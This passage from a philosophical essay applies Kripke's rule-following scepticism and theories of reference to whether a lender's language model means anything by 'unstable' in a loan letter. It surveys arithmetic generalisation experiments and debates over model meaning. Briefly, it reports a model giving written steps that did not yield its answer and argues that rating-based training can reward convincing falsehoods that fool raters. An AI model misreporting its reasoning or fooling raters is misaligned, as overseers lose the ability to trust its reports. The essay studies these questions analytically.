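Ginsborg's reply draws on her view that to mean something by a word, a speaker must regard her uses of it as appropriate. A child who has learned to count by twos, but knows no rule about adding, says "42" after "40" and takes this to fit what she has been doing. Ginsborg calls this sense of fit primitive normativity. The woman can likewise tell the sceptic that 125 fits her earlier answers without first proving that she meant addition. This seems to be how people would respond to him. But the man who never carries is equally sure that 28 fits, so it's hard to see how a sense of fit could make him wrong.

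Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about the speaker. People may say that Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, and they stop saying it if he starts giving bizarre ones. This practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way she does. Someone who had been alone on an island since birth would have nobody to disagree with him, so whatever seemed right to him would be right.

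This answer allows for error. The letters about foreign salaries are wrong because competent English speakers, shown the payslips, would refuse to call those incomes unstable. Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite too, and that whatever seems right to the whole community will be right. For the auditor, that is much less worrying than a model that can't be wrong about anything. A deeper objection is that there must be definite conditions under which people may say "Jones means addition", and the sceptic can ask what fixes them. Kripke's answer may therefore need the facts about meaning that it was supposed to do without.

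Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that an ongoing practice holds a human speaker to a rule, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record" of judgments about fixed cases. That describes tests fairly, but people also correct models in other ways. If the translator's complaint led the lender to retrain its model, people would have corrected the model's use of the word.

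### Kripke on machines

None of these replies draws on the speaker's internal workings. Anyone with access to a model can read its weights, and these might show which function it computes. Kripke considered a similar idea about calculating machines in a long footnote to his book, and then in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs the lecture from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that mental states are something like the states of a running program.

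A machine with fixed memory can't multiply every pair of numbers, so always giving the product can't be what makes it a multiplier. We could say instead that it runs an abstract program for multiplication, which has no memory limit, but any physical machine that runs the program will sometimes make mistakes and will eventually break. Everything the machine will ever do fits both multiplication and "nultiplication", which Burgess defines as a function that gives the product for numbers below some N, larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, and 0 otherwise.

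The physics of a machine doesn't include what the machine is supposed to do, so physics alone can't determine what counts as a malfunction. This means we can't establish that a machine multiplies by saying that it would give the product if it didn't malfunction. If it returns 0 for two gigantic numbers, it has malfunctioned as a multiplier but worked perfectly as a nultiplier. We don't notice the problem with an ordinary calculator because we know what its designers wanted, but a calculator that had fallen from the sky would have no designers to consult.

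Philosophers still disagree about how much Kripke's criticism proves. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual explanation of how physical systems compute functions survives the criticism and isn't circular. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends the criticism to physical computers and leaves open which of a computer's users would get to stipulate what it computes. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) claims that physical properties alone never make a physical thing follow a logical or mathematical rule.

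The lender's model does have designers, who intended its chips to multiply the weights by other numbers, so a chip that returns the wrong product has malfunctioned. But when the model writes "unstable" about a steady foreign salary, all of those multiplications can be correct. No engineer wrote a procedure for using the word. At most, the developers had a general intention, such as for the model to write as competent English speakers do. If that intention counts, the letter is a mistake because of what the developers intended, not because of anything in the weights.

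Reading the weights doesn't answer the sceptic's argument. The sceptic had already allowed the woman to know everything about herself, and weights are more facts of that kind. Suppose the auditor finds an internal state that becomes active for fluctuating incomes and for foreign salaries, and that causes the model to write "unstable". The weights fit both the description of this state as a fluctuation detector that misfires on foreign salaries and the description of it as a detector of both kinds of income that never misfires.

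They can still help an auditor who accepts something like David Lewis's reply. A model that used "unstable" for quunstable incomes would need some way of responding to the length of the file. If nothing in the weights does that, quunstability is a poor interpretation. The sceptic could say that the model is a quunstability detector with a part missing, but a part is missing only relative to some purpose, and nobody built the model to detect quunstability.

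### Adding longer numbers than in training

Barman and colleagues turned Kripke's example into an experiment. They trained six language models on 50,000 additions each, with numbers of up to n digits, and then tested them on longer numbers. The rule for adding doesn't change with length, so a model that had learned it should be able to add the longer numbers too. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

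| Model | n | Up to n digits | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | 30.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OPT-125M | 6 | 36.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

Barman and colleagues say their models score near the maximum at the trained lengths, but only three of the models do. When they gave the models special encodings of numbers, all six scored above 97% at the trained lengths, but none got more than about 10% right when the numbers had three or four extra digits.

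Other tests used models that had already learned arithmetic in their general training. To see whether a model could form an abstract rule and then apply it, the researchers paired each of 214 school word problems with a new problem of the same structure. In one pair, the first problem says that Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they solved the new problems directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but they scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their own formulas. When the researchers raised the largest number in each problem to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5%.

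In a third test, the prompt gave a procedure for adding column by column, and the model had to write down every intermediate step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right at five digits and 39 of 100 at 35 digits. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit answers came with correct steps. Asked for 55900 + 40560, the model wrote steps that lead to 100000 but gave the correct answer, 96460, so the written steps did not produce that answer.

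These failures could mean that a model has no rule for addition, or that it has one and executes it badly. People also make mistakes on 35-digit sums, and nobody concludes that they don't know how to add. The word problems suggest bad execution, since much of Qwen3-32B's trouble seems to have been calculating with large numbers. It wrote the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems, but with 13-digit numbers it got only 90 of those 191 right. When the researchers gave it the same numbers already matched to their variables and let it solve the problems directly, it scored 45.3%, hardly better than with its formula.

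The addition results are harder to explain in that way. If Lucie-7B had a general procedure and occasionally slipped on a digit, one or two extra digits would have lowered its score only slightly, but it fell from 98.60% to 13.60%. Some part of its method depended on the lengths it had seen. That part may have been how it handled long numerals rather than how it added them, which Barman and colleagues say their tests don't exclude. Their most successful intervention gave Qwen3-0.6B a way to line up matching digits, with no instructions about carrying. Its score rose from 0% to 72.85% at one or two extra digits and to 34.20% at three or four. So at least for that model, part of the problem was keeping track of the columns.

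All this concerns how the models produce their answers, not what "+" means when they write it. Kripke's sceptic does not predict that a model will fail on longer numbers, although Barman and colleagues write that the plus/quus problem predicts this collapse. The woman in Kripke's story answers 125, the correct sum, and the sceptic's argument would apply equally to a model that never got a sum wrong. Failing on longer numbers also does not show that a model means something other than addition. The researchers could mark its answers wrong only by taking "+" to mean addition, as a teacher does with a child who can't yet carry.

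The results also come from models that are small by current standards, with at most 70 billion weights, and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' option to reason at length before answering. We therefore can't infer from these results how the strongest models add. Still, the auditor has a good reason to test the lender's model on files longer than those in its training, because good performance on short files may not carry over.

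### The same doubt about people

Kripke's argument can't by itself show that a model's reasons have less determinate content than a person's. Applied to the translator's letter, the argument is that the model's past use of "unstable" fits many meanings, so the letter has no determinate content. But a human loan officer has also used the word in only finitely many files. If the argument works against the model's letter, it also works against the officer's, and against the auditor's report on both. Boghossian observed that the sceptical arguments rely only on features of content, not on features of the things that have it, so they apply to anything said to have content.

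It doesn't follow that people and models are equally well off. People do mean things by their words, so the sceptic must have made a mistake, and it may concern something on which people and models differ. To show that models are worse off, one would have to name a fact that fixes what the loan officer means and show that the model lacks it.

Some of the replies offer little hope of finding a difference between a model and a person. A model has dispositions, and auditors can examine them more thoroughly than they can a person's. Its use of a word might shift more than a person's with irrelevant details of a file, but that would be a difference of degree, and somebody would have to measure it. Naturalness is a property of meanings, not speakers, so it favours "fluctuating" over "quunstable" for both. If meaning depends on what a machine is supposed to do, the model might even have an advantage,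 since its designers can say what they intended and nobody can give such testimony about the human brain.

Ginsborg's reply would distinguish the loan officer from the model if people have a sense that their uses fit and models don't, though it would first have to answer the case of the man who never carries. Some philosophers hold that meaning is a basic fact that nothing else explains. On that view, the loan officer could mean something by "unstable" while the model meant nothing, but anyone who said so would need a reason to think the basic fact is present only in the officer's case. Kripke complained that this view leaves the nature of such facts a mystery, and that mystery makes it hard to say what would count as a reason.

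Correction by other people is a more promising candidate for what fixes a word's meaning, because it leaves evidence. When the loan officer calls a steady foreign salary unstable, a colleague can object, and the officer will probably stop. An auditor can check whether the model is corrected in a similar way by asking who reads its letters, whether they complain about the wording, and whether the complaints ever change what it writes. Even if the complaints change nothing, the model learned the word "unstable" from text by people who had been correcting one another for centuries.

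## Whether a model's words inherit their meaning from human use

If a newcomer can acquire a word's meaning just by picking the word up from others, the auditor can ask what "unstable" means in English without finding anything inside the lender's model that gives the word its meaning. People seem to learn most of their vocabulary this way, but philosophers disagree about whether a language model can.

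### How people borrow meanings

*Semantic externalism* is the view that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on facts outside her head. Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* gives one of the main arguments for this view. Parents name a baby, and the name passes along a chain of speakers. Someone who picks up the name much later still refers to the person the parents named, even if most of what she believes about that person is false.

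Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about the word "water". Twin Earth is an imaginary planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

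Tyler Burge's example is closer to the loan letter. A man with arthritis in his ankles comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is a disease of the joints, and he accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and private history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. There, the sentence "My arthritis has spread to my thigh" is true. Since the man is the same in both cases, the difference must come from the people around him. He shows *deference*, which means using a word with whatever meaning it has among the people one got it from. Burge thought the same was true of words like "contract", which nobody introduced by pointing at a sample.

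### Words with histories

People who doubt that models mean anything often start from the fact that a model trained on text has only encountered marks. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch recounts how Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare a language model to a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people ashore. The octopus might imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but it can't connect the word to coconuts because it has never been on land.

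Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the marks in training text aren't bare marks. They ask us to imagine Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke texts this sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so he must have referred to Peano, although the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone. The argument runs as follows:

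1. A speaker can refer to something without having met it, being able to recognise it, or believing anything substantial and true about it.
2. What connects a word to the thing it refers to is the word's history in a community of speakers.
3. A model's training text consists of words with histories of this kind.
4. The model is connected to those histories in the right way.
5. Therefore, the model's words refer to what they refer to in the community.

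Mandelkern and Linzen defend the first three premises and leave the fourth open. They find it initially somewhat plausible, because chatbots converse much as other speakers do. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that displays text and sends out messages from his brainwaves. If Izzy gradually learned to converse through the screen, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano, even though his only contact had been with text. This is a good reply to the octopus thought experiment, but someone who thinks that a speaker needs intentions will say that Izzy, as a human being, has them.

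### What a history leaves open

The second premise also has critics. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, "water" refers to H₂O and not XYZ because H₂O was the liquid in the word's history. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, asks why it doesn't refer to oxygen instead. All the H₂O that people have called "water" contained oxygen, so oxygen is part of the word's history too, and that history can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen.

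One answer is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who would call a pure sample of H₂O "water" but not a pure sample of oxygen. This works only if speakers defer just to what chemists say when doing science, since, as Ostertag points out, chemists also ask for water at lunch, and what they get isn't pure. It's hard to see what would pick out just the scientific uses if the speaker's beliefs and intentions play no part. Even in the laboratory, a chemist will use water to warm a flask that she would reject for an experiment sensitive to isotopes.

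This is a serious problem for the claim that history gives words their meanings, but less so for the claim that a newcomer can borrow them. If English speakers have somehow settled whether "water" means H₂O or oxygen, a child who learns the word can adopt their meaning without settling the question herself. But English speakers may not have settled which of the two readings of "unstable" is correct. If most of the incomes people have called unstable were both variable and likely to stop, then both properties were present throughout the word's history, just as H₂O and oxygen were for "water", and a model that inherited the word would have the same problem.

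Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, raise a more basic objection to externalism, which they think works at best for names and for substance words like "water". There is no object at the start of the chain for "democracy", and "here" refers to a place only if the speaker is somewhere. Adjectives and adverbs are also a problem. If John and James are chasing each other, John may be chasing athletically but not skilfully, while James chases skilfully but not athletically. Baggio and Murphy argue that no single event could have all these features, so the words must reflect how people think about the event. They hold that words are instructions to a speaker's mind, and that people, rather than words, can refer to things. Language models lack the mental systems that the instructions are for.

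One could reply that there were two chases. More importantly, a speaker can defer to others about "unstable" even if there is no object at the start of a chain. Burge's patient deferred to a practice of definition and correction, and lenders and applicants can correct each other about "unstable" in the same way. Baggio and Murphy are right, though, that an argument about "Peano" doesn't automatically extend to an adjective.

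They also recognize that if "Peano" in a model's output refers to nobody, then "Peano taught in Bologna" isn't false, and the public can hold the output to account only through "competing interpreters and interpretations". To solve this, they propose that a model's sentences can be *about* a topic without referring to anything. That isn't enough for an auditor, because "income is stable" and "income is unstable" are about the same topic.

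### The case for meaninglessness

The main argument that model outputs have no meaning at all comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Hattiangadi is also one of the critics of the claim that meaning is normative, and this argument doesn't depend on any "ought". It has two premises:

- A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
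- Language models can't have those intentions.

The argument for the first premise uses ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat, so they assume she means a cricket bat. Most people would still judge her statement false. Her intention seems to determine what she said, even when the context and her audience's interpretation favor the other meaning.

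The same goes for pronouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. Words like "tall" need a standard of comparison. If Malik is a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. "Unstable" also needs a standard, since the translator's earnings may vary a lot compared with a nurse's salary but very little compared with other freelancers' earnings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model wrote any of these sentences with no relevant intention, nothing would determine which claim it had made.

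These cases show only that the sentences' content might be indeterminate, not that the sentences would be meaningless. If nothing is stuck in the window, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false on both readings. Showing that the sentences would be meaningless takes a more general argument. Marks have no meaning in themselves, and people could have adopted any number of conventions for using them, so a speaker's intentions have to determine which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car if the speaker is speaking British English and about footwear if she is speaking Canadian English.

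Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat". For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, she has the required intention if her concept of the mammal leads her to speak. She doesn't have to silently choose a language before each sentence, which nobody does.

Even so, the fact that intentions decide these matters when present doesn't show that nothing can decide them when intentions are absent. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, describes sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When their bank's computer sends "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank had either in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the bank's general policy supplies the intention. But then the intention needn't belong to whatever produced the words, and a lender can have a general policy too.

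### The aardvark

Externalists can reject the first premise by saying that a speaker needs only the right history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen a principle they call *weak deference*, on which a word has its conventional meaning when its user got it by interacting with a community that uses it with that meaning. No intention to defer is required. (Mandelkern and Linzen are more cautious than this. They allow that a speaker may need a "lightweight" intention to go along with her community, and they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children.)

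Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Kripke himself against weak deference. He wrote that someone who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark lacks this intention. He got the name from a community that used it for the emperor, but he uses it for the aardvark.

The example shows that a speaker can break the chain by deciding to, but not that he must decide to keep it. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, reports that Koch considers a weaker condition, which requires only that the user of a name not intend to use it differently from the people he got it from. A model with no intentions meets that condition automatically. Ants do too, so something else has to connect the model to earlier speakers. Koch thinks training does this, because it makes the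 model use words as they are used in its training text, so the model keeps their reference fixed by design rather than by intention.

Green objects that the weaker condition is too weak. If someone who had been talking about Barack Obama told us she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had referred to him. That seems right in her case, but perhaps only because people normally have such intentions, so her denial would suggest something odd was going on. The example is weaker evidence about a system that never has such intentions.

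A different weakness in Koch's view is that a chain can shift without anyone deciding to break it. Kripke noted that "Santa Claus" began as the name of a real saint and now refers to a fictional character. If training can keep a word's meaning fixed without an intention, more training might also change it without one. The lender's model could then have come to use "unstable" for foreign salaries without anyone at the lender choosing the word as a euphemism.

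Green's own account does not depend on the chain. He could say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it meant. As long as he used the words in a way that was sensitive to Swahili grammar, they would have their usual meaning, and he might even say something true. J. L. Austin called this a *phatic act*. Dust that settled into the same letters would mean nothing, because grammar had no influence on where it fell. Language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words, including "and" and "unstable" as well as names, have their ordinary linguistic meaning. Koch has since defended the Kripkean approach against Green in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025).

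Green's conclusion is attractive because it requires so little, but it doesn't settle what "bat" means in Sita's sentence. The word's ordinary English meanings include both the mammal and the cricket bat, and sensitivity to grammar isn't enough to determine which is meant, because the two nouns behave alike grammatically.

### Whether "bat" always gets the same vector

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise depends partly on a claim about how models work. A model turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to a mammal or sports equipment, so no internal state involving that vector could settle which one the model meant.

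This is true of the first step only. The model starts by looking up each token in a table, and the entry for "bat" is the same every time. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at other positions. For a model that writes from left to right, we can simplify this to

- v₀(i) = E(xᵢ)
- vₖ₊₁(i) = vₖ(i) + Fₖ(vₖ(1), …, vₖ(i))

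where xᵢ is the token at position i, E is the table, and Fₖ is what layer k computes. The first line depends only on the token. The second also depends on everything before it, so after one layer the vector for "bat" in a text about caves can already differ from the vector for "bat" in a text about cricket.

Mandelkern and Linzen cite evidence that the differences between a word's vectors match differences in its sense. In 2019, Coenen and colleagues found that the vectors BERT, an early language model, produced for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for the different senses, so one can often tell the sense of a particular use from its vector. Mandelkern and Linzen add that if a model uses "kiwi" to mean the bird, we should expect it to give other birds a higher probability as well.

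BERT reads a whole sentence at once, while chatbots typically write from left to right, which matters for Sita's example. If a model begins a text with "A bat is stuck in the window", its vector at "bat" depends only on "A bat". Later positions can depend on the whole sentence, but even the whole sentence doesn't settle which kind of bat is meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a point here. Two people can say the same words with different thoughts behind them, but a model has no private thought that could decide between senses the text leaves open. Given the same text, its internal activity is the same apart from small numerical variations, so it can't mean the mammal on one occasion and the cricket bat on the next.

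But Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own example of a typical exchange is different. A user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". The question comes first, so the vector for "bat" in the answer can carry the information that the topic is mammals. The one-vector claim therefore doesn't support their view that there is "no fact of the matter" about what "bat" means in that answer.

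One of their other arguments for the second premise is that distinct vectors still aren't meanings, because any set of vectors could be interpreted in endlessly many ways. This argument is unaffected by the correction, but like the argument about plus and quus, it applies to Sita's neurons as much as to a model's vectors.

They also argue that a model learns only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens and any intentions it has are to predict them. But a model may have to keep track of things other than tokens in order to predict them. A model that predicts the rest of a story about a bat will do better if it distinguishes the animal from the sports equipment. Models also don't learn only to predict text from a dataset, since reinforcement learning rewards whole answers, which may not match anything anyone has written.

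Models also divide text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning (Baggio and Murphy mention that one tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness"). But letters don't match them either, and people read perfectly well. Finally, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that models choose tokens partly at random and so can give inconsistent answers to the same question. If this randomness removed the meaning of a model's words, a developer could restore it by making the model always choose the most probable token.

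The argument that a model can't distinguish the senses of a word fails for most text, though it still applies when nothing in the text favours one sense. Whether a model has anything that counts as an intention remains open.

### Designers, photocopiers and dominant causes

Wheeler argues that a model's output gets its meaning from the intentions of the people who built the model, even if the model itself has none. A thermostat doesn't intend anything, but when it displays "70.3 F", it displays a truth because its designers built it to show the temperature. He thinks language models are likewise built to produce true answers. On his view, if an exact copy of a model came together by accident, it would write the same sentences, but they would be neither true nor false.

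Wheeler rejects Koch's chains. He thinks training text only supplies data about which words follow which, so what its writers meant is irrelevant, just as what Kant meant is irrelevant to someone counting the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's answers about how it works. These are weak evidence because, according to the answers themselves, ChatGPT was repeating public documents and had no insight into its own processing. The answers also included the claim that its words inherit their references from human sources, which sounds closer to Koch's view.

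A thermostat's designers decided what its digits would stand for, but no developer decided what "unstable" would mean when the model writes it. Intending the model to write true sentences can't give its words their meaning, because a sentence must mean something before it can be true. The developers also intend the model to write as English speakers do, but that explains at most why its words count as English, and English speakers still determine what those words mean.

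Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, even though the photocopier has no intentions. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the view, a model's output has a similar derived meaning because the training text was meaningful and the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. They object that a model writes new texts instead of preserving existing ones as a photocopier does. They also imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with English's grammar and word patterns but very different meanings. A model trained on their writing would end up with the same weights, so it seems to be sensitive to the patterns and not to what they mean.

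An externalist can accept all of that, because the example has the same structure as Twin Earth. Two speakers who are internally identical can mean different things by "water", and two models with identical weights could mean different things by "unstable" if one learned it from English and the other from English*. The example does count against the idea that a model detects meaning, but a model wouldn't need to detect a word's meaning to inherit it.

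Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), go further than most externalists and drop attitudes such as intentions altogether. They think theories of reference contain assumptions that suit only humans. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. For example, Luke's "Peano" denotes Peano because most of the information in Luke's mental file under that name comes from Peano, however garbled it is.

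Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer is the dominant source of what the model associates with the name, a letter telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be about the boxer. This objection again assumes one vector per name. A model that separates the different Muhammads by context might have something like a separate file for each, with its own dominant source. Their other objection, that most effects don't represent their causes, is harder to answer. Cappelen and Dever need to explain what makes a vector a representation.

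### Meaning by pretence

If model outputs are meaningless, it's surprising that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with a case like that of the ants. If an ant's trail happened to spell out the sentence about the bat, Sita would read it as a sentence without trying, and one of the two meanings would come to mind. In effect, she would be pretending that a competent English speaker had written it. They call what she attributes to the trail *ersatz meaning* and think people also attribute it to chatbot outputs.

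Readers choose ersatz meanings that make a model's answer relevant and likely to teach them something. Someone who has asked about flying mammals, for example, will take "bat" to mean the animal. No reading is correct, so the best one is whichever gives her the most knowledge. Choosing a reading this way works well when she wants to learn about mammals and the model is generally reliable.

Choosing the reading on which the model's stated reason is most likely to be true works badly for an auditor. She wants to know whether the reason is true, and this policy would make it hard to find the reason false. An auditor who accepts the pretence should therefore fix her reading of "unstable" before she looks at what produced the verdicts, and apply the same reading to every letter.

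### Whose "unstable" the auditor should use

If Mandelkern and Linzen's fourth premise is true, or if Koch or Green is right that models use words with their usual meaning, the auditor should give "unstable" its usual English meaning. The lender then can't defend a letter that calls a steady foreign salary unstable by saying that its model uses the word in its own way. Green's view rules out this defense most firmly, because it holds that a few speakers can't change what a phrase means. "Beg the question" came to mean "raise the question" only after a great many people had misused it. On Green's view, the letter would be false in English however the lender trained its model. On Koch's view, whether the letter was false would depend on whether the later training had preserved the word's connection to earlier use.

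English speakers aren't a single community, though. Loan officers might use "unstable" mainly for incomes that are likely to stop, and applicants for incomes that go up and down. In an earlier version of their paper, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) conceded that a model may belong to many speech communities and that this could make its reference indeterminate, though they added that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's discussion of "boot" suggests a way to choose between meanings. A speaker in Toronto can't use "boot" to mean the trunk of a car if she has no reason to think her listeners will understand her. The lender's letters go to applicants, so if the two groups use "unstable" differently, there is more reason to give it the applicants' meaning.

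If Wheeler is right, the auditor should also ask for the instructions that the developer and the lender gave the model. Suppose the lender told the model to call an income unstable when it varies by more than a third from month to month. That settles both the sense of "unstable" and the standard of comparison. If the instructions only require plain English, she still has to go by how English speakers use the word.

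Cappelen and Dever's principle is little help with the word "unstable". In the text that models train on, people probably call governments, buildings and software unstable more often than incomes, so the word's dominant source might have nothing to do with money. Baggio and Murphy would say that the letter concerns the translator's income and that the auditor supplies any more definite reading herself. She and the translator can still discuss the letter to the extent that their ideas of instability overlap.

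For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the model's word "unstable" has no meaning for the auditor to use. But the lender sends the letter, and its staff have intentions. If they adopted the model's sentence as their own explanation and intended applicants to read it as ordinary English, the sentence in the letter could mean something even though the model's output didn't. It would be the lender's claim about its model, and the lender might not know whether it was true. This wouldn't extend to the model's reasoning trace, which nobody at the lender wrote, read or sent. An auditor who found "unstable" there would have to supply the meaning herself.

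## Meaning fixed by function, by a practice or by the best interpretation

An auditor wouldn't have to supply a meaning for "unstable" if the model's training or behaviour had already given it one. Philosophers have developed three accounts of how that could happen. On the functional account, an internal state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to keep track of. On the practice account, a sentence means what its speaker must be ready to defend and to accept as a result of saying it. On the interpretationist account, a sentence has the meaning assigned by the interpretation that makes best sense of the speaker overall. Philosophers developed these accounts with animals and people in mind, and the three can give different answers about the translator's letter.

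### What a state is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because animals still have hearts because past hearts pumped blood. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea explain representation in a similar way. Some brain cells respond to edges in what an animal sees, and animals have these cells because responding to edges helped their ancestors. On this view, a cell that fires when there is no edge is malfunctioning, and so misrepresents the scene (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*).

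On this account, a state can represent something even if it is usually wrong. A rabbit that bolts at every shadow is rarely fleeing a hawk, but the state that makes it bolt still represents a hawk, because rabbits have that state thanks to the few times a hawk was there.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the account to answer the *vector grounding problem*, which is how a language model's vectors can be about things in the world, and not just related to other vectors, without depending on people to interpret them. Stevan Harnad raised the same difficulty for symbols in 1990, when he asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, since looking up a symbol only leads to more symbols.

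A camera wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Linking the vector for "dog" to an image of a dog only raises the question of what makes the image represent dogs. What the vector needs, according to the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), is to meet two conditions:

- It carries information about something in the world.
- It has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

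The first condition is easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it carry information they got from other people's words. A model's training text can carry information about incomes in the same way. The second condition is harder to meet because it depends on what training rewarded.

### What training selects for

In the first stage of training, a state survives if it helps the model predict the token that a human author wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such a state can have the function of tracking the world, not only words, because tracking the world can be the most efficient way to predict words. People can describe one situation in a huge number of ways, so working out the situation takes less capacity than memorising the descriptions.

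Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that its internal activity recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When they altered this activity so that an opponent's disc became the player's own, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board.

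That is good evidence about Othello, where the rules limit which moves can appear in a transcript. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the same thing to happen only in limited domains. Text about incomes is less helpful because its writers make mistakes. Suppose loan officers often call freelancers' incomes unstable without checking whether they vary. A model that predicts the officers' letters will do better by tracking what officers write than by tracking which incomes are unstable. If training selected a state for tracking what officers write, the state is accurate whenever an officer would have written "unstable", so the model makes no error when it repeats the officers' prejudice.

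Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about training on human ratings. Raters often have instructions to prefer truthful answers, so whether an answer earns a reward depends partly on how the world is. Training then preserves states that help the model give true answers, and when the model gives a false one, those states have failed to perform their function. But raters can be fooled, and a plausible false answer earns the same reward as a true one. One could therefore say that the states' function is to produce answers that raters believe, which would make a convincing falsehood a success.

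This argument also applies only to subjects on which raters demanded accuracy. A rater with the translator's file can check whether the translator's income varies, but not whether the variation produced the verdict. Ratings could therefore give the model a state whose function is to track unstable incomes without giving it one whose function is to track the causes of its own verdicts. The model's "because" would then have to get its content from another source, such as ordinary English.

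The lender might instead reward verdicts that match what borrowers later did. If the model writes "unstable" in its reasoning trace before the verdict, training will favour whichever use of the word leads to accurate predictions. The word's function will then be to mark incomes associated with missed payments, whether or not those incomes fluctuate.

In the letter, "unstable" comes after "Declined", so it can't have helped produce the rewarded verdict. Training may still make the word more common, because it typically reinforces the whole successful answer. But the word is then like the heart's thumping, which accompanies something useful without being useful itself. This training could therefore give the word a function in the trace but not in the letter.

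Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a relatively marginal stage of training made the difference between a model that represents things and one that doesn't. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, similarly argues that this kind of training adjusts a model's output without much changing its internal representations, and so leaves its core semantic capabilities largely as they were. But a state can acquire a function without changing, if training preserves it because it helps earn the new reward. If training leaves the state alone because the reward doesn't depend on it, the state acquires no new function. To distinguish these cases, we would have to know whether training would have removed the state if it had stopped being useful, and small changes to the weights don't show that.

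Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the vector grounding problem concerns the link between representations and the world, but holds that the problem is still unsolved.

### Flies, pellets and monthly swings

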